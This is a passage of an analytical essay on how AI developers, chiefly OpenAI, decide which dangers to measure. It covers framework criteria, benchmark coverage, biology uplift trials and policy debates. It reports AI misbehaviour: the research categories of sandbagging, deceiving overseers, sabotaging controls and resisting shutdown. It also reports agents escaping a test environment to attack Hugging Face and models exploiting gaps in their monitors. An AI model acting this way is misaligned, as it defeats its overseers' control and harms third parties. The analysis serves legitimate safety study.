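3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** With the tools of 2021 and no advanced AI, the harm could not happen at that scale, at that cost or at the hands of that actor.
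5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from running its course.

Three categories passed in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research.

None of the criteria concerns whether a harm has already happened. In a footnote, OpenAI says that experience with past models is an important guide to existing risks, but that net-new risks may require safeguards against harms that "have never been realized". This is nearly the opposite of Yankelovich's fourth step.

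Two of the criteria count against well-documented harms. Even the total losses from online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 fall far below OpenAI's severity threshold, and ordinary phishing is not net new. Someone who followed these criteria would therefore leave out phishing but test for a biological attack that has never occurred.

### Dangers that await a test

OpenAI can place a capability that misses one of the criteria in a second group, the Research Categories. For these it promises to work out how the harm could come about, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings where it can. It does not promise to measure them for every major release. The group had five members in April 2025:

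| Research Category | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it |
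| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat |

Some of these capabilities need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others may do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked dangers.

OpenAI's treatment of the nuclear category comes closest to the drunk's reasoning. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but that makes the danger hard to see without showing that it is small. OpenAI also points out that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which an AI system can't supply, and those barriers do make an AI-enabled nuclear attack less likely. It has not ignored the danger, since it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do.

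The pass-or-fail form of OpenAI's criteria matters more than any single decision, because a harm that can't be measured fails them no matter how severe it is. Under the search rule described earlier, a place that is hard to search can still be worth searching if the possible find is valuable enough.

OpenAI says its criteria drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. Meta's framework had four criteria: a harm had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability was not a separate criterion, but Meta counted a harm as plausible only if it could describe and simulate a threat scenario, which is a kind of testability requirement. This is arguably less demanding than OpenAI's measurability criterion, since a company can simulate a scenario without knowing how closely the result reflects the chance of real harm.

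### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as a separate risk. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not keep it even as a Research Category.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but did not explain which criterion persuasion failed.

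In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune to OpenAI's decision to give persuasion a lower priority. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended OpenAI, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

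The anonymous researcher's point applies to only part of the problem. Researchers can measure whether talking to a chatbot changes people's minds. Goldman and Kahn mention a Cornell and MIT study in which such conversations were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. It is much harder to tell from such a result whether a model could help someone swing an election, because that also depends on who hears the messages and what rival campaigns do. Persuasion might therefore fail OpenAI's second criterion because the available tests don't closely track severe harm. But tests for biological weapons have a similar gap, since a model that answers laboratory questions well may still not enable a novice to build a weapon. OpenAI must decide how large a gap it will accept in each case.

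In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed the fifth criterion instead. He accepts the criterion's purpose, since a company can worry less about a harm that people can correct after it starts, but he argues that a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people out of correcting it. This objection is strongest for the extreme system described in the 2023 version and much weaker for a model that writes somewhat better political advertisements, which other people can notice and answer.

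OpenAI replaced testing for persuasion before release with rules and monitoring. It still treated persuasion as a real risk, so the last step of the McNamara fallacy does not apply to its decision. But monitoring mostly catches misuse that has already begun, while the framework is meant to help OpenAI prepare beforehand.

### Should a danger have to be measurable?

The best argument for requiring a danger to be measurable is that a company can't be held to a threshold nobody can test. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that "could manipulate society", but has no test for this. Managers with a launch date to meet can always decide that the model is below the threshold, and nobody can show that they are wrong. Test results don't remove the need for judgement, but they give employees and outsiders evidence they can use to challenge the managers' decision.

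The drawback is that a danger may get less attention because the science of measuring it is immature. Mowshowitz thinks a company will fail if it defends only against threats it can describe in detail. He preferred the 2023 version, which treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of their own. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary of that version, also lists a process for identifying unknown risks. Under version 2, OpenAI can add a danger once it learns of it, but a danger nobody has described fails the first criterion because it has no causal path to assess.

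Developers sometimes leave out a danger for reasons other than the difficulty of measuring it. In April 2025 Mowshowitz pointed to RepliBench, a new set of tests for autonomous replication, as a sign that AI systems were close to being able to copy themselves. OpenAI said it did not track autonomous replication because its account of how the capability would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. That is a judgement about plausibility, which a better test would not settle.

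Safeguards that depend on a hard-to-measure capability can lead to disputes, as happened in February 2026. OpenAI treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. For models at this level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, before large-scale use inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

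OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition, which favours the Midas Project's reading. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical newsletter article, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to assess long-range autonomy.

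OpenAI assumed that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity when it wasn't sure. It took the opposite approach to autonomy, concluding that the model didn't have enough to require the safeguards even though it couldn't test for this robustly. The second decision comes close to Yankelovich's third step, treating what isn't measured as unimportant, but OpenAI may have had other evidence for it.

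The dispute supports both sides of the argument about measurability. As defenders of measurable thresholds would predict, nobody outside OpenAI could show that the model had crossed a threshold that had no robust test. But leaving autonomy unmeasured also weakened the protection against cyber risk, which OpenAI did track. One remedy is to assume that a model has a worrying capability until there is good evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI already proposes something similar for sandbagging, where a model may be hiding its abilities. Evaluators can then use a cautious upper estimate of those abilities instead of the model's test score.

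### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can take actions, such as running code, as well as produce text. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

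Long-range Autonomy was still a Research Category at the time. Version 2 of the framework remained in force, and in May 2026 OpenAI had called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The category's definition gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example. OpenAI had described this kind of danger 15 months before the attack, but had not promised to test every major model for it.

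It is less clear that this status weakened oversight of the agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest, namely its main training runs and the internal use of its most advanced models, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

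Regular tests of long-range autonomy might have corrected that underestimate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a week after the attack, describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff who used it on a limited scale saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Its tools for measuring long-range autonomy were therefore weak in the summer of 2026, as one would expect for a Research Category.

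Making autonomy a Tracked Category might still not have prevented the attack. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, which OpenAI did track. The framework also includes safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment", but that may not cover a test run. An evaluator could have rated the model's autonomy correctly and still run the test without enough monitoring.

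California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has yet tested this claim. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the allegation is true, better criteria for choosing what to test would not have fixed the problem, because evidence of the danger was already available and OpenAI failed to notice it or act on it.

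### What OpenAI has changed since

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and described changes it had already made. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble and pass any they find to more powerful systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

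Autonomy is hard to measure, and under the new rule OpenAI no longer has to establish that a model can act alone for long periods before monitoring it. It only has to judge whether the model is as capable as Sol and whether it will use tools. A mistake about autonomy should therefore do less damage, although a mistake about general capability could still leave a model unmonitored.

Tracking a capability can change how a developer handles a model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. The framework has no comparable threshold for long-range autonomy.

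OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework seems unfinished, and the company did not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it, and says the company is working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections during research, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI had changed how it monitors its models, but its published criteria for choosing dangers were still those of April 2025.

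OpenAI will also give four independent organisations access to its internal models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One stated aim is to find failures that OpenAI may not have anticipated, and so would not have listed as dangers to test for.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

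Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is an indirect measure of what a model can do and an even less direct one of what it will do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Pachocki acknowledges two limits of perplexity. Scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and they don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss gains that make a model better at long tasks. The scores OpenAI published also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

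### Lists that governments set

A government can also name the dangers, so that a company cannot leave one out because it fails the company's own criteria. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other serious risks. The code calls for measurable risk levels, but the four named risks stay on the list even if good measures don't yet exist.

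In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet this code and a California law. It covers all four of the EU's risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its earlier framework the year before. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The table compares how the two documents and the EU code handle each danger.

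| Danger | OpenAI's own framework, April 2025 | EU code, July 2025 | OpenAI's document for regulators, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Named | Three levels of risk |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Named | Three levels of risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Named | Under research |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
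| Other loss of control | Mostly under research | Named | Three levels, still exploratory |
| Manipulation | Left out | Named | No defined levels, still exploratory |

OpenAI put manipulation back on the list under legal pressure, but without a way to test for it. The company says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The section on loss of control goes further and describes, for example, a model that can find and exploit gaps in the systems monitoring it. The document was already public when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

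In June 2025 the United States government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and from chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" probably means that an evaluator can show the danger in a test. It can't mean that the harm must already have occurred, because nobody has documented an AI-enabled biological or chemical attack.

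On that reading, CAISI's focus resembles OpenAI's second criterion and could have the same weakness. The examples omit manipulation and loss of control, which are both hard to demonstrate with current tests. The word "demonstrable" also doesn't specify who should demonstrate a danger. If CAISI waits for others to demonstrate a new danger before studying it, it will depend on companies or academics to look for dangers where the evidence is poorest.

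## What do published AI tests cover, and what do weapons tests measure?

OpenAI and other developers put biological weapons near the top of their lists of dangers, but the tests that developers most often cite in public contain very few questions about weapons. Most come from general-knowledge exams and tests of bias. This looks like the streetlight effect, although the studies that found the pattern counted questions rather than money or effort, and none compared weapons with fraud. Ease of measurement more clearly influences testing within the weapons domain, where evaluators have many quiz scores and very few laboratory results.

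### The questions in standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators score the same way for every model so that they can compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks match the EU's Code of Practice. They searched public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

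The researchers took 13 capabilities from the code, such as helping with a cyberattack, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as making things up. Experts labelled 597 questions by which of these each one tested, and a question could have more than one label. Three language models then labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely, then labelled the whole set.

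| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
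| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column weights every benchmark equally so that the largest, MMLU, doesn't dominate. Bias has a smaller share there than it would if every question counted equally, because 96 per cent of the bias questions come from a single benchmark.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2 per cent of the questions, weapons for 1.7 per cent, cyberattacks for 0.8 per cent and loss of control for 0.4 per cent. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent of the total, test manipulation itself. The weapons figure is also too high, since only 17 of the 3,396 questions behind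 it are about weapons.

Even the hallucination total overstates how much developers test for hallucination. Most of it comes from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model that gets a date wrong hasn't necessarily made anything up. The total therefore mostly reflects how many exam questions developers use, and those questions weren't written to find dangers.

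Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to "methodological convenience" and partly to history, since people worried about visible failures such as bias long before models could act on their own. Choosing tests for convenience would be a streetlight effect. The history might be one too, if researchers studied those failures because they already had examples of them, but the count doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

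The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the researchers did not include these among the six benchmarks they analysed. They also excluded confidential evaluations by outside groups, reasoning that the public can't use them to hold a company to account. Their results show that the most widely shared question sets provide almost no information about weapons, but they don't show that developers neglect to test for weapons risks.

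### Tests written for safety

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only for risks that researchers already understand, typically with fixed prompts that the paper describes as "optimized for ease of measurement". Another 33 test for new forms of a familiar risk, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

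Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out. Yankelovich thought the damage came from forgetting the omissions, but a reader who sees a safety score without such a statement isn't told about them.

Most of these benchmarks also ignore how bad a failure is. Some 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. If a model writes one insult and one set of usable weapon instructions, a pass-or-fail score counts two failures. Giving both harms the same weight is arbitrary, like the numbers Yankelovich criticized.

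One of the remedies that Yu and colleagues propose is to adjust each score for how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful content. Such requests made up 0.14 per cent of a large sample of real conversations, so about 7 in every 100,000 requests would lead to a hateful answer. Weighting by how common requests are makes sense for common harms, but on its own it would make the risk from weapons look negligible. If one request in ten million sought help with a biological weapon, a model that answered every one of them would still look about 700 times safer on weapons than on hate. Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying likelihood by severity, which would correct this if someone is willing to estimate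 the severity.

### What the coverage studies can't settle

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates agent benchmarks' coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high, whereas Prandi and colleagues found five questions on autonomy among nearly 195,000. The two results are compatible because Prandi and colleagues looked mostly at exam questions, while the 2026 paper covers tests for systems that act. But the five-question count is out of date as a measure of the whole field.

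*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, most of them from independent evaluators. It looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the treatment of the workers who label data. The developers' reporting was sparse, and on bias and environmental impact it was declining. Independent evaluators covered bias more thoroughly. The developers' sparse reporting conflicts with a simple streetlight theory, which also predicts that developers would report plenty about harms they can measure easily today.

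A developer can measure its electricity use more easily than it can estimate the chance of an epidemic, so difficulty of measurement can't explain the lack of published energy figures. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a rule. This is closer to the problem of a teacher who is paid by test scores and neglects whatever earns no bonus. Developers may also measure things they don't publish. Reuel and colleagues excluded biosecurity tests, so their study can't show whether work on weapons displaced work on bias.

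None of these studies measured money or staff time, and the number of questions is a poor proxy for either. Researchers can produce thousands of bias questions by changing the names and groups in a template. One laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time but would add no questions to the count. An institute could spend most of its budget on weapons tests and still appear, by number of questions, to focus mainly on bias.

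### Coverage compared with expert ratings

Judging whether the coverage is lopsided also requires some idea of which dangers are worst. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

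For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to estimate how likely each level was over the next five years if nobody took new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table lists the five of 24 risks with the highest average severity beside the closest question categories in *Bench-2-CoP*. The match is rough because the two studies categorize risks differently, and some questions appear in more than one row.

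| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Closest benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 3.49 | 21.5% | About 700 |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | At most 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | None |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 104,640 |

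The benchmarks hold over 2,000 times as many questions about false information, the best-covered risk, as about weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought weapons and cyberattacks more likely to cause a catastrophe, but they rated the average severity of the two risks almost equally. They therefore did not consider false information minor, which suggests that benchmark designers did not simply pick whatever was easy and trivial.

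Published AI tests have no questions about the concentration of power or races between developers because neither is a property of a model. No test of a language model could show whether two companies are cutting corners to beat each other. Someone who relied only on model tests would leave out both risks, however severe they were.

The experts' percentages deserve caution. Some of the panel volunteered through a public form. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom only 163, or 20 per cent, completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than their peers. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Those who have chosen to study a danger may be more inclined to think it serious. In other forecasting studies, specialists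 have given extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled general forecasters did.

These biases probably inflate all the percentages, so the order of the risks may be more reliable than the figures. Even the order is uncertain at the top, where only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The study supports the modest conclusion that people who work on AI risk take weapons at least as seriously as the failures that standard benchmarks mainly test for.

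### From quizzes to the laboratory

Methods of testing AI models for biological weapons risk differ enormously in cost. The cheapest is a quiz for the model, and the most expensive is a trial in which people do practical work in a laboratory.

| Kind of test | What it takes | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about biology | Experts write the questions once, and software can then test each new model | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
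| Practical troubleshooting questions | Specialists write harder questions and answer them too, for comparison | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
| Novices solving problems on a computer | Dozens of people, working for hours with or without AI | Whether they could do the work by hand |
| Novices working in a laboratory | Many people, a safe and equipped laboratory, and weeks of work | Whether they could succeed without the laboratory provided for them |

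AI systems have done very well on the cheaper tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from earlier work.

Zhang and colleagues then ran an uplift study on computers. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several AI models and others used only the internet. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, with a 95 per cent range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts.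 That comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small, and ten people without a science background answered most of the shorter questions.

A low score on an easy-to-run quiz is useful because a model that doesn't know the basic facts is unlikely to teach them to anyone. While models did badly, evaluators could reasonably start with quizzes and often stop there, provided they had drawn out the models' full ability. A high score is much less informative, because a model that helps a novice build a weapon would do well on the quiz, but so would a model that knows plenty of biology and makes little practical difference. Once models outscore the experts, giving them another quiz resembles the streetlight effect, since it tests what is easy to measure rather than whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

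### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of practical laboratory work. The researchers describe it as a test of whether quiz results carry over to the lab. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

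Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five people without it (6.6 per cent) did so. A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered anyone, but with so few people finishing, it isn't strong evidence that AI failed to help either. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant in groups of this size.

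The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But when all participants were counted, the two groups' success rates on individual tasks did not differ significantly.

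Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. The range makes a tenfold improvement on such tasks look implausible for those models and users, but a doubling is still plausible.

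### Why the quizzes and the trial disagree

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A virology quiz can be a valid test of whether a model knows virology but a poor test of whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

Besides knowledge, the laboratory work required steady hands, clean technique and the ability to notice when something had gone wrong. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a technique more clearly than text can describe it.

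A quiz also gives the model a clear question with all the necessary details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The models in the trial often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in computer-based tasks, where AI models working alone often outscored novices using AI.

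A quiz score is an average over separate questions, while a laboratory procedure can fail at any step. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of getting each of ten steps right has about an 11 per cent chance of getting through all ten without a mistake (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Participants in the trial could make repeated attempts, which helps, but each attempt takes time. An AI system could therefore help people with many of the steps and still have little effect on how many finish in eight weeks.

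Neither kind of test can show how dangerous the systems are. Participants in the trial had an equipped laboratory but weren't allowed to ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker would have to find a laboratory but could ask for help. The trial studied novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give fewer wrong answers. Tests of ability also can't measure how many people would want to attempt an attack.

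Slow trials can fall behind when the technology changes quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. An evaluator can give a quiz to each new model before its release, but can't easily repeat an eight-week trial each time. Hong and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies were rare and either brief or limited to about ten people. Evaluators chose to study this risk despite the lack of recorded attacks, but they have still mostly used the tests that are easy to run.

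### Questions for models and tests for agents

For agents, answering questions differs even more from carrying out a task. An agent chooses a long series of actions and adjusts after seeing what each one does, while a quiz records only a single reply. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, lasted days. Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of safety benchmarks consist of isolated, single-turn exchanges, which can't reproduce such behaviour.

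In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues counted 813 questions as tests of whether a model is misaligned with human intentions, but most of these come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could explain Kant's ethics correctly and still delete a company's files to finish a task sooner. Prandi and colleagues therefore call for interactive tests in simulated environments, where evaluators can watch what a model does.

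Such tests also have validity problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that benchmarks can rank the same systems differently because they vary in which risks they cover and how they measure them. A developer could therefore cite whichever benchmark makes its agent look safest. Question-based tests remain useful for checking what an agent knows, since it can't carry out a plan that depends on facts it lacks and can't look up.

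Agents may also make the existing uplift studies less informative. Hong and colleagues measured how novices performed when they asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work themselves. If AI models working alone already outperform the novices they are helping, a novice who hands all the computer work to an agent might do better than one who asks it questions. The novice would still have to do the laboratory work but would no longer need to know what to ask.

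## Should observed AI harms come before hypothetical ones?

Fraud victims can say how much money they lost, but nobody knows yet how much AI would help someone build a biological weapon. Some scholars and politicians conclude that governments should deal with observed harms first and act on predicted ones only when the evidence is strong. They have a good case against expensive restrictions based on guesses. There is a much weaker case for not investigating a danger at all, and few of the scholars argue for that.

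### Why start with observed harms?

Voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent and biased decisions already have victims. Those victims can describe what happened, and governments can help them, whereas money spent on a catastrophe that was never going to happen helps nobody.

Claims about observed harms are also easier to test. If one bank starts delaying suspicious payments and its customers' losses fall while those of other banks' customers don't, the delay probably works. But if a government restricts AI models to prevent an epidemic and no epidemic follows, it can't tell whether the restriction worked or the danger was never there.

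Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that laws aimed at observable failures let legislators act without first agreeing on whether superintelligent AI is coming. She expects engineers to learn from today's failures how to make stronger systems safe, much as aviation improved its inspections over decades. That works if the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones, which people worried about catastrophe dispute.

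People can also imagine any number of dangers. An official who had to guard against every catastrophe that nobody had ruled out would quickly run out of money. She has to choose among them, and the obvious way is by how likely each one is.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the available estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poor for this purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. An astronomer can use a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. A forecaster without similar cases or a good model can only offer her own judgement. They argue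 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on judgement alone.

Estimates of hypothetical harms vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among skilled general forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade each other.

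It is hard to settle this by trusting whoever has the better record on other questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it. The second does too, except that she never answers below 1 per cent, so she says 1 per cent even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would get the better score under a common scoring rule.

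That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. This is still more than most forecasters will ever answer. Even a perfect record on rare earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

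The argument is strongest for extinction, because nothing like it has happened. It is weaker for a biological attack or a large cyberattack, because both have precedents and researchers can test some of the steps involved. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree.

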